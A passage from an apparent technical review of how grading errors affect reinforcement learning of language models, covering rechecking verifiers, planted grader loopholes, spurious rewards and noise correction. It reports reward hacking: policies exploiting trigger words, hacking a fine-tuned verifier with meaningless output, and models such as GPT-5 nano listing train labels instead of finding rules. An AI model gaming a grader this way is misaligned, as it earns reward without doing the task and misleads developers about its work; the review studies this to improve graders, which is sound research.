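| Policy and training questions | Rechecking model | Rule alone | With rechecking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang: Qwen2.5-7B, DeepScaleR | untuned, 1.5 billion parameters | 55.0 | 57.3 | 2.3 |
| Huang: Qwen2.5-7B, Skywork-OR1 | general-verifier (fine-tuned) | 58.7 | 60.6 | 1.9 |
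| Huang: Qwen2.5-7B, general science | general-verifier (fine-tuned) | 41.4 | 45.0 | 3.6 |
| Xu: Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math | TinyV | 51.8 | 54.5 | 2.6 |
| Xu: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Big-Math | TinyV | 57.2 | 60.0 | 2.8 |

The scores are average accuracies on mathematics benchmarks, except in the third row, where the test was GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gain was largest where the rule's recall was lowest.

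Rechecking added 25.7 per cent to Huang and colleagues' training time on DeepScaleR and 6 per cent to Xu and colleagues'. One likely reason for the difference is that Huang's rechecking model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, while TinyV only outputs "True" or "False". Xu and colleagues also trained a version of TinyV that reasons first. Policies trained with it performed about equally well, but a run took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

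The size of these gains warrants caution. Huang and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which inflates all their results, and neither team reports repeated runs. Xu and colleagues chose training questions that had already produced false negatives, so a developer training on an ordinary mixture should expect smaller gains. One of their four benchmarks, HardVerify-Math, also consists entirely of questions on which PRIME had rejected a correct answer. Without it, the average gain falls from 2.6 points to 0.2 for the general model and from 2.8 to 1.6 for the mathematics model.

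That may underrate TinyV, because PRIME scored the other three benchmarks. Training with TinyV puts less pressure on a policy to avoid answer formats that PRIME cannot parse, so PRIME may have marked some of the policy's correct answers wrong on those benchmarks. Testing both policies on ordinary questions with the same independent judge would settle this.

A more accurate grader does not always produce a much better policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which xVerify, a model fine-tuned to compare answers, was far more accurate than Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Fine-tuning can also make matters worse. When Huang and colleagues used their fine-tuned rechecking model, the policy learned to hack it by submitting a single symbol or meaningless text, although general-verifier and xVerify were not hacked.

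### The case for leaving false negatives alone

A developer could reasonably decide to do nothing when the possible gain is only two or three points. A rejected correct answer earns 0, so the policy misses a reward it deserved. A false positive is worse because it reinforces a wrong answer.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It defines J as 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate, and predicts that as long as J is above zero, grading errors mainly lengthen training. A grader with a recall of 0.94 and no false positives has a J of 0.94, so the policy should need about 6 per cent more steps to reach the same point. If that is right, training slightly longer adds less overhead than Huang and colleagues' 25.7 per cent. Gupta and Joshi held J at 0.3 in code generation, and the policy scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives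 and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

Other experiments on code also suggest that policies can tolerate a good deal of reward error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems and reversed all rewards in randomly chosen groups. With a fifth of the groups reversed, the average score stayed within one point of clean training, though the uncertainty range includes a loss of almost three points.

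These results do not transfer well to the rejections in this section. Plesner and colleagues draw new errors each time a question comes up, and they note that this does not model a grader's persistent blind spots. A grader that cannot read inequalities rejects every one on every pass through the data, so repetition does not average the error out. Their errors also included both false acceptances and false rejections, and they say that their attempt to vary the two separately cannot settle whether precision or recall matters more. When they reversed the verdicts on individual rollouts at a rate of 10 per cent, which is closer to what a rule-based grader does, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864.

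Experiments have also gone against the prediction that extra training closes the gap. Huang and colleagues report that the difference between the rule-based grader and the hybrid persisted as training went on. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests the prediction directly on GSM8K, with injected errors of both kinds and two small Qwen2.5 models. More rollouts per question did not remove the gap in accuracy.

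A false negative can still affect training. Suppose all eight rollouts find the right interval, but seven write it as (−∞, −5) and one writes k < −5. A perfect grader would mark all eight correct, and the question would contribute nothing to the update. A grader that can't parse the inequality gives the eighth rollout an advantage of −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of eight. Little is lost if the policy only learns to prefer one notation, as policies often do, but the update also penalizes the sound reasoning in that response.

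On hard questions, rejecting correct answers removes training signal. Early in Xu and colleagues' runs, the rule-based grader PRIME marked every rollout wrong for 50 per cent of the questions, while the language-model graders did so for 35 per cent. For about one question in seven, then, the policy had produced a correct answer and GRPO learned nothing from it.

Tolerating false negatives therefore seems sensible for questions with numerical answers, where a good grader misses perhaps one correct answer in twenty and cleaning up strings will recover some of those, but it is much harder to defend when recall is 0.47. Gupta and Joshi accept the preference for rules as a defence against reward hacking, and think that replacing rules with a language model is dangerous mainly when the policy can trigger the model's false positives. Using the language model only to recheck rejected answers reduces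 this risk but does not remove it, because the policy can still reach the model by producing answers that the rules reject.

Many developers avoid the problem by keeping only questions whose answers are easy to check, but this can lower the trained model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues trained one set of policies on 5,000 questions with plain answers from DeepScaleR and another on their 5,000 questions with hard-to-check answers, using PRIME as the grader for both. On HardVerify-Math, the general model scored 53.0 per cent after training on the easy-to-check questions and 58.6 per cent after training on the hard-to-check ones, even though PRIME kept rejecting correct answers to the latter.

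## What training does with a grader's errors

An audit measures a grader on a fixed set of responses, but in training the responses shift with every update towards whatever the grader rewards. Two graders with the same error rate in an audit can therefore produce very different models, depending mostly on whether something in the response triggers the errors.

### Random and systematic error

Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. A grader that accepted each wrong response with a 20% chance, whatever its wording, would make random errors. The probability of a systematic error depends on something else about the question or the response. If a grader accepts every wrong response that contains the word "Certainly", the error is systematic and the word is its trigger.

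A policy cannot learn to exploit random grader errors. Suppose a grader accepts one in five wrong responses at random, and one of those it accepts opens with "Certainly". GRPO reinforces that opening along with the rest of the response. But the grader rejects four in five later wrong responses with the same opening, and it accepts wrong responses with other openings just as often. Over thousands of rollouts these updates cancel out, and only correct answers still raise the average reward. If the grader instead always rewards "Certainly", the updates consistently reinforce the word. The false positive rate stays constant under random error, but in this case it may start near zero, because the untrained model seldom uses the word, and climb as the model learns to use it.

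False negatives work the same way. A policy can learn to avoid a notation that the grader always rejects, but it can't learn to avoid rejections that happen by chance.

Graders that compare strings, numbers or formulas are deterministic programs, so their errors are all systematic, apart from the occasional timeout. But the policy cannot exploit all of them. For example, if the stored reference answer is wrong, the grader misjudges responses to that question, and the policy cannot change the reference by rewording its response. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable only when the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

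### How random error shrinks the signal

Suppose a grader accepts 10 per cent of wrong responses and rejects 20 per cent of correct ones, both at random. A correct response then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.1, a gap of 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. This gap is the J introduced above, 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, also known as Youden's index. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a bonus that every response receives has no effect and only the gap matters. As long as J is above zero, correct responses still earn more on average, and the update is weaker but still in the right direction.

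GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which random errors change too. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that these errors shrink the update, multiplying it by J times the ratio of the clean standard deviation to the noisy one. The table applies the large-group version of this formula to the grader above.

| Correct responses | Advantage gap, perfect grader | Advantage gap, with errors | Signal kept |
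|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 8 | 2.07 | 1.46 | 70% |
| 1 in 8 | 3.02 | 1.79 | 59% |

The harder question loses more because the accidental rewards spread out a group in which nearly every response would otherwise have earned 0.

*Rate or Fate?* tested how well J predicts training, using GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. The researchers flipped the unit tests' verdicts at fixed rates and did five runs of 1,410 steps for each setting.

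| J | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Problems solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The untrained model solved 12.8 per cent of the problems. The scores are in the order expected from J, and at J = 0 the model barely improved. In the last row, a wrong response earns 0.6 on average and a correct one earns 0.5, so training taught the model to give wrong responses.

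J does not explain why the two settings at 0.3 differ, but the standard deviation explains at least part of the difference. If every rollout in a group of eight has the untrained model's 12.8 per cent chance of being correct, the grader that only makes false rejections gives a learning signal about a quarter stronger than the grader that only makes false acceptances. Most responses are wrong at that stage, so when a grader accepts 70 per cent of the wrong ones, correct responses are a small share of those it accepts.

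The experiments stopped after two passes through the data, so they cannot show whether the noisy runs would have caught up, as the paper's theory predicts. The theory also gives two reasons for doubt. First, many developers add a penalty for drifting from the original model, and training then settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller J weakens the reward's effect, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the policy then settles at a lower accuracy. (The experiments in *Rate or Fate?* set the penalty to zero.) Second, false negatives slow the last stretch of training. With a perfect grader, the share of wrong responses eventually falls as 1/t², where t is the number of steps, so halving it takes about 41 per cent more steps. With random false negatives it falls as 1/t, so halving it requires doubling the number of steps.

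The effect of grader errors also depends on how they are grouped. When Plesner and colleagues reversed all the rewards in a fifth of their groups, each of those groups pushed the model in exactly the opposite direction, which left on average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the push that correct rewards would give. Reversing single verdicts within a group did more damage in their runs, possibly because it also scrambles the ranking that GRPO relies on.

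### Planted errors in decimal sums

Egashira and colleagues published the most direct test of systematic grading errors in May 2026. They chose a task that has a perfect grader, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. This let them plant errors in a copy of the grader and measure how much those errors harmed training. They trained two models not yet tuned to follow instructions, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the Allen Institute's OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions with four rollouts per question.

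During training they recorded both the reward the policy received and the oracle reward, which is what a perfect grader would have given. Afterwards they tested each model on 500 new questions, sampling 16 responses to each. The untrained Qwen model got 20.6 per cent right and the untrained OLMo model 16.2 per cent.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B, correct | OLMo3-7B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
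| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct responses containing `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct responses without `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers off by less than 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers off by less than 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
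| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models often used `\[`, which opens a displayed formula in LaTeX. A grader that rejected correct responses containing it delayed learning. The policy first stopped using it, then learned arithmetic almost as well as before. Random errors also mostly caused delay, but when the grader rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. It is unknown whether it would have caught up.

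Accepting near misses made the policies level off early. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, a 10 per cent tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. By about step 50, nearly all of the policy's wrong answers fell inside this window, so the grader accepted them. From then on, most groups contained only rewards of 1, so their advantages were zero and they did not train the policy to get the last digits right.

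With "python", the models lost the skill completely. They started writing what looked like a Python program followed by a made-up output block, rather than adding the word to a normal solution. In one example, the output given for the sum above was −33.054. With "Certainly", they put the word at the front and then mostly did the arithmetic properly, so their performance levelled off instead of collapsing.

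The broad pattern held over three random seeds, under two other training algorithms and in a model with 32 billion parameters. It weakened when the trigger worked only some of the time. When "python" earned a false reward in 80 per cent of cases, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50 per cent, the policy did not exploit the word at all.

### Which triggers a policy takes up

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words using conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect grader would have given the responses that contain the trigger. If it is positive, responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group.

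Suppose that in a group of eight, two rollouts are correct, two are wrong and contain "python", and four are wrong without it.

| Rollouts | Advantage, perfect grader | Advantage, grader that pays for "python" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| 2 wrong with "python" | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| 4 wrong without "python" | −0.58 | −1.00 |

The conditional advantage of "python" here is −0.58. The faulty grader reinforces the fake programs as strongly as the correct solutions. Accuracy falls as fake programs spread. Once every rollout contains one, all the rewards are equal, so training doesn't push the policy back toward correct solutions.

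How often the untrained model produces the trigger matters as well. The team sampled 10,240 responses from OLMo and collected three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of them. They did a separate training run for each of 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for a quarter of the 119 with a negative one. Each run rewarded the model for producing the chosen phrase.

| Phrase that earns a reward | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final oracle reward |
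|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Rewarding a phrase that accompanies good work causes a plateau even if the phrase is fairly rare, because the policy learns to use it while learning the task. Rewarding a harmful phrase causes a collapse if the phrase is common at the start, but a rarer one tends to disappear. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model rewarded for it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. With four rollouts per question, a phrase in 5.9 per cent of responses appears in about 22 per cent of groups, while one in 12.8 per cent appears in 42 per cent. In the remaining groups the grader is accurate, and training teaches the policy to add.

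Gupta and Joshi's summary is that accuracy loss follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The four runs above do not fit a simple product. The product for "Let me verify" is closer to that for "reason step by" than the product for "add the first" is, yet "Let me verify" did the least damage of the four. Frequency and the sign of the conditional advantage seem to matter separately.

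Both factors depend on the model as much as on the grader. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" in these experiments, so the same loophole did not harm it.

### Half the tolerance, more harm

An error rate measured before training can even rank two graders in the wrong order. Egashira and colleagues halved their grader's tolerance window, so that it accepted near misses only above the correct answer, or only below it. The grader with the halved window accepts strictly fewer wrong answers than the one with the full window, but training with it went worse, especially for OLMo.

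The likely reason is that the two windows have different centres. Suppose the reference is 100 and the tolerance is 10 per cent. The symmetric window runs from 90 to 110, so a policy that is unsure of its arithmetic does best by aiming at 100, though it gets no extra reward for precision within the window. If the window runs only from 100 to 110, a policy that aims at 100 loses the reward whenever it lands slightly low, so it does better to aim too high, near 105.

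String graders can easily end up with lopsided acceptance windows by accident. A containment check with the reference 12 accepts 12.9 and rejects 11.9. A grader that truncates decimals instead of rounding them before comparison accepts only numbers on one side of a positive reference.

### Escaping a grader that rejects English

To test how much a policy would change to avoid false negatives, the team built a grader that rejected every correct response that the language-detection program langdetect classified as English. At first almost every correct answer earned 0. The false-negative rate then fell quickly as Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo repeated English words in a way that made langdetect misidentify the language. Both models then learned arithmetic, though later than usual.

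Even an extreme false negative caused only a delay here, because the policy could work around it without affecting its arithmetic. No such workaround exists when the error depends on the question. For example, a grader that could not parse matrices would give the policy no signal on matrix problems, however long it trained.

Grader errors can also interact. In one run the team combined the ban on English with a reward for "Certainly". Qwen switched to Chinese, where it did not need the word, and still learned, though late. OLMo collapsed completely.

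### Lists, second boxes and near misses

Nobody has measured conditional advantage and initial frequency for loopholes in real string graders, so most of what follows is inference from the decimal sums.

If the oracle is strict equality, every list of answers counts as wrong, so listing several answers under a containment check has a strongly negative conditional advantage. By the pattern above, a policy that often lists answers before training should collapse on the strict measure, and one that rarely does should stop listing them. Wu and colleagues saw answers grow longer under token recall, which fits the first prediction, but they did not report how often the untrained model listed candidates. The second prediction is uncertain because this case differs from the decimal sums in two ways. A list earns a reward only if it includes the right answer, so the policy must still know which candidates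 are plausible. The decimal sums were also learnable, so correct solutions soon competed with the trigger, whereas on a question the policy cannot answer, the only rollout with a reward may be a list.

A second boxed answer can trigger a grading error only if the grader accepts any matching box. Reasoning models often correct themselves, so second boxes may well be common before training. Their conditional advantage could be positive or negative, because a second box can come from a successful check or from indecision. A developer can find out by sampling a few hundred responses from the untrained model and counting how many of those with two different boxes end on the right answer.

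There is more direct evidence on near misses. The planted tolerances of 10 and 100 per cent were far wider than the one in ten thousand that lets 10,001 pass for 10,000, but the team also tried one in ten thousand with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and training still levelled off. Wider tolerances made this model collapse, probably because it could already produce nearly correct answers and the grader did not reward improving them. A narrow tolerance therefore offers little protection once a policy is accurate enough to land within it. In a mixed collection, off-by-one answers should only do damage on questions with large whole-number references. The tolerance window is symmetric there, and the decimal results suggest that training would plateau, though no one has tested this.

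### What 58 studies support

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of grader errors in an October 2026 survey and concluded that an error's structure matters more than its rate. In their account, random errors mostly slow learning, exploitable false positives cause plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger gradually reduce accuracy or have limited effects.

The first two kinds of error have very different effects. In a study the survey covers, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, which left J at only 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, rewarding a single word took their Qwen model from 85.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent. The policy cannot trigger some errors, such as wrong reference answers. When Zhu and Kang replaced references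 with the model's own mistakes, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with a tenth replaced and by 9.8 points with all replaced.

The survey has less evidence about exact-match graders than its total of 58 suggests. Most of its exploitation cases involve language models acting as judges, or test programs that the policy could overwrite. Rule-based checkers were the graders in the cases with planted errors in decimal sums and in a logic benchmark where models listed labels instead of finding the rule. Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so their survey does not independently confirm that study.

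They also acknowledge that 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model, and that several central results rest on one seed or one pairing of policy and judge. This matters because models differ a great deal. For example, Lv and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent of questions had flipped rewards, although J was 0.4, for which the theory predicts only slower learning.

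Gupta and Joshi also list conflicting advice that they could not reconcile. Some researchers tell developers to favour precision, and others tell them to maximise J. For example, the first rule would favour a grader that accepts no wrong answers and rejects 40 per cent of correct ones, while the second would favour a grader that accepts 15 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 5 per cent of correct ones.

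| | J | Precision, half of responses correct | Precision, a tenth correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |
| Grader B | 0.80 | 86% | 41% |

B has the higher J, and A has the higher precision. If B's false positives are random, B is probably the better choice, at least once the policy gets a fair share of answers right. If a feature of the response triggers them, the 15 per cent rate may soon rise, and A is much safer. A string grader's errors are almost never random, so the advice to favour precision suits it better.

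The survey cites Plesner and colleagues for that advice, but their experiment could not separate the two kinds of error because it applied each one to a whole group. A false positive on its own set every reward in the group to 1, and a false negative on its own set every reward to 0, so either error removed the comparison within the group.

### Random rewards that raised scores

A higher test score does not prove that the policy learned anything from the grader. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, with GRPO for 300 steps. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points when a coin toss decided the reward, compared with 29.1 points under correct grading. It rose by 24.1 points when only wrong answers were rewarded, and by 13.8 points when any response with boxed content was rewarded.

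A grader that decides by coin toss accepts half of correct responses and half of wrong ones, so J is zero and the theory predicts no improvement. Improvement from random and other uninformative rewards was mostly confined to one family of models. These rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse.

Shao and colleagues trace part of the gain to the Qwen model's habit of working through problems in Python code that is never run. Before training, 65 per cent of its responses did this, and they were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the others. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, about 90 per cent or more of responses contained code. Writing Python had a positive conditional advantage in this model, but it was very harmful in Egashira and colleagues' smaller Qwen model.

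But using code more often cannot explain the whole gain. If every response had used code and accuracy with code had stayed at 60.9 per cent, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards.

Researchers disagree about the rest, and Gupta and Joshi describe three explanations. The first is that GRPO's limit on each update favours what the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random. The second is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the remainder of 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. The third is that the starting model was strong. Researchers who favour this explanation think the effect of the limit is too small to explain the gains, and some models outside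 the Qwen family also gained. Shao and colleagues' own results on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which postdates their models, lend some support to the second explanation, because correct grading had a clear advantage while the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

A developer who fixes a grader and sees accuracy rise by two or three points should not assume that the fix caused it. A control run with random rewards takes as much compute as any other run, but it shows how much the model would have gained without an informative reward. It is also worth testing a second family of models, and using a benchmark released after both families.

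### Correcting the gradient

If a developer knows how often the grader errs, arithmetic can undo the average effect of random errors. El Mansouri and colleagues adapt a method from supervised learning with noisy labels:

corrected reward = (reward − false positive rate) ÷ J

With 10 per cent false positives and 20 per cent false negatives, a reward of 1 becomes about 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes about −0.14. Correct responses then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0, as they would under a perfect grader.

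Subtracting one constant from every reward and dividing by another has no effect by itself in GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which leaves the advantages unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, or keep GRPO and divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without grading errors. They tested the Dr. GRPO version on GSM8K with random grading errors at known rates.

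| Policy | Wrong accepted / correct rejected | No errors | Errors, uncorrected | Errors, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10% / 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40% / 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10% / 20% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40% / 50% | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction helped in every row but recovered less than half of the loss in three of them. In the fourth, the corrected Llama model beat the same model trained without errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a form of regularisation. A simpler possibility is that it gives the reward more weight. Once the group mean is subtracted, the corrected rewards are the original ones divided by J, so every advantage grows by the same factor, here 1.43, while the penalty for drifting from the original model stays the same. An error-free run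 with a larger weight on the reward would test this.

They also tested it on learned reward models, whose error rates they estimated from a fifth of the training questions. The largest gain was 6.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B with a reward model that rejected 39 per cent of correct answers and accepted 2 per cent of wrong ones.

The correction does not identify which responses the grader misjudged, so it would increase a false reward for "python" by the same factor as a deserved one. It should therefore make an exploitable loophole worse. This is also an inference, since Gupta and Joshi found that no one had tried these corrections on exploitable errors.

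A string grader's errors are mostly false negatives, and a single rate for all questions is not enough to correct them. If the grader rejects 2 per cent of correct whole numbers and 40 per cent of correct intervals, the interval questions need a much larger correction. El Mansouri and colleagues leave rates that vary by question to future work. Cai and colleagues came closer to this with a method that needs only the false negative rate, which it estimates during training by sending about a tenth of the grader's rejections to a small language model. According to Gupta and Joshi, when false negatives depended on format, this method reached 31.2, compared with 20.4 for uncorrected training. With real graders, it gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based grader alone. It failed when reference answers were replaced with the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

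### Bringing in a perfect grader now and then

Egashira and colleagues tried a different remedy, replacing the faulty grader with the perfect one at regular intervals. Where training had levelled off, using the perfect grader for one step in ten removed the plateau and left only a delay. For "python", the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect grader at every second step.

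In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to write "Certainly" while also getting the sum right, which earns reward from both graders. After that, the faulty grader rewarded every rollout, so its steps contributed nothing and the policy learned only from the steps with the perfect grader. Collapse is harder to stop because the steps with the faulty grader reinforce the wrong behaviour until the trigger is universal, and by then the policy may have lost the skill that the perfect grader would reinforce.

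A calculator can grade sums perfectly. For mathematics with free-form answers, the closest substitute is a strong language model, which costs more to run and makes errors of its own. Any substitute has to check the responses that the string grader accepts. The rechecking models that Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used receive only the responses it rejects, so they miss wrong answers that it has already rewarded.

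## Whether a matching answer shows that the task was done

Even if a developer fixed every error described so far, so that the grader gave a reward of 1 exactly when the final answer was correct, the reward would still depend only on the answer. A model can sometimes reach a correct answer without doing the work the question was meant to require, and it would receive the same reward.

Some researchers have nevertheless treated exact match as impossible to game. Gupta and Joshi give as an example *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the paper on PRIME, a training method that shares its name with the grader in Xu and colleagues' audit. In describing their experiments, Cui, Yuan and colleagues remark that they follow recent research in adopting exact match as "unhackable rewards". They cite three earlier works, including *DeepSeek-R1* and *Tulu 3*,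 but do not defend the claim. Earlier in the paper, they warn that rewarding only the outcome may encourage "spurious solutions with incorrect processes but correct answers", which is one of their reasons for adding a second reward that scores every token. The "unhackable" remark makes most sense as a comparison with learned reward models, which can give a policy high scores for style alone.

The argument's premises are that a response earns the reward only if the graded answer equals the reference, that a model produces that answer only by working it out, and that working it out is the task. The conclusion is that a model can earn the reward only by doing the task.

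Many graders in use don't require the answer to equal the reference. They accept a list that includes the reference, several boxed answers if any one matches, or a number that is only close. A developer can fix all of these problems by comparing a single whole number exactly, but a lucky guess or a shortcut to the right number would still earn the reward.

### Guessing and the size of the answer space

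If a question has n equally likely answers and all eight rollouts in a group guess at random, the chance that at least one earns the reward is 1 − (1 − 1/n)⁸.

| Question | One guess is right | At least one of eight is right |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 50% | 99.6% |
| Four options | 25% | 90.0% |
| Ten options | 10% | 57.0% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

On four-option questions that the policy cannot solve, nine groups in ten still contain a rewarded guess, and GRPO reinforces whatever working came before the right letter. When the answers are whole numbers up to 999, fewer than one group in a hundred contains a rewarded guess, but the lucky rollout then gets the largest possible advantage.

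The last row assumes that the model has made no progress on the problem. If the model correctly works out that the answer is a positive multiple of 7 below 100, only 14 candidates remain, and eight independent random guesses include the right one 45 per cent of the time. A large answer space therefore protects best against a model that is guessing without any progress.

If the developer wants the model to work out the answer, a correct blind guess is a random false positive. On four-option questions the false positive rate is 25 per cent and J is at most 0.75, which should mostly slow learning. Guessing does more harm when it succeeds more often than reasoning. Suppose a tempting wrong option misleads the policy so often that its reasoning finds the right one only 15 per cent of the time. A response that skips the reasoning and names a random letter succeeds 25 per cent of the time, so GRPO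 reinforces skipping the reasoning. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier medical study, Med-RLVR, in which models learned to answer without reasoning.

Guo and colleagues also give a formula for how often flawed reasoning earns a reward:

chance of an undeserved reward = (1 − λ) × s + λ/n

The chance that a model picks the right option without doing the task is (1 − λ)s + λ/n, where λ is the share of blind guessing, n is the number of options, and s is how strongly the model favours the right option for bad reasons, such as the others being obviously wrong. If λ is 0.5, s is 0.8 and n is 4, the chance is 0.4 + 0.125, or about 53 per cent. Adding six equally weak options would lower it only to 45 per cent. Keeping four options but making the wrong ones convincing enough that s falls to 0.1 would lower it to about 18 per cent.

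Researchers cut the questions of MMLU-Pro, a ten-option benchmark, down to two options, trained two models on them with GRPO, and tested the models on the ten-option version. The table gives the models' accuracy after training with different wrong options.

| Wrong option kept for training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest, as the model itself chose | 53.2% | 47.0% |
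| All of them (ten options) | 58.6% | 50.1% |

Obviously wrong options clearly hurt results. Convincing options beat random ones by less than a point, so the evidence that they make up for having only two options is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The λ/n term in the formula does not depend on how convincing the options are, so more convincing options discourage elimination but do not affect blind guessing.

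Several developers have avoided the problem by removing or rewriting such questions. According to Guo and colleagues, the developers of the reasoning models Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 either discarded multiple-choice questions or made them open-ended. *UloRL* (2025), on training models to write very long outputs, reports converting multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions into short-answer ones to prevent the model from guessing without understanding. *FEVO* (2025), on models for finance, calls guessing from a few options a reward-hacking risk and describes a similar conversion. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes deleting the choices from science and mathematics questions so that the model had to produce the answer itself.

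Converting multiple-choice questions to free-form ones makes answers harder to compare again. The Seed1.5-VL team compared answers with SymPy and had to remove questions whose reference answer was a complex phrase. Questions such as "Which of the following is true?" can't be converted either, because they make no sense without their options. Conversion reduces lucky guesses but causes more correct answers to be rejected, which is a good tradeoff when the answer is a number but a doubtful one when it is a sentence.

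### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

Even if no model ever guessed, an answer could match because the grader asks for less than the question does. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, published the clearest case in April 2026. Each of their puzzles describes some trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a logic rule that explains the labels. If train0 has a red car and goes east while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car", written as a logic program:

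```prolog
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).
```

Many different rules can be correct, so the usual grader runs the model's program and checks that it assigns every train its given label. It compares labels exactly, whereas a string grader compares text. But the question includes the labels, so a model can pass by writing `eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).` without finding any pattern.

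Helff and colleagues detect this by running the same answer on a copy of the puzzle with the trains renamed, for example from train0 to t1, and colours and other attributes unchanged. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of train names fails. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original and fails on the copy. Each model answered 1,000 puzzles once, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows some results for the hardest 250. The last column adds the two before it, which gives the score that a grader checking only labels would have reported.

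| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Score from labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 (0.4%) | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 (24%) | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 (74%) | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 (3%) | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

GPT-5 nano would have ranked well above GPT-5 on the label check, even though it found a real rule in 3 per cent of the hard puzzles and GPT-5 found one in half of them. Some shortcuts were also hard to spot by eye. GPT-5 once wrote an answer in the form of a general rule, but its conditions were the names of particular cars, joined by "or".

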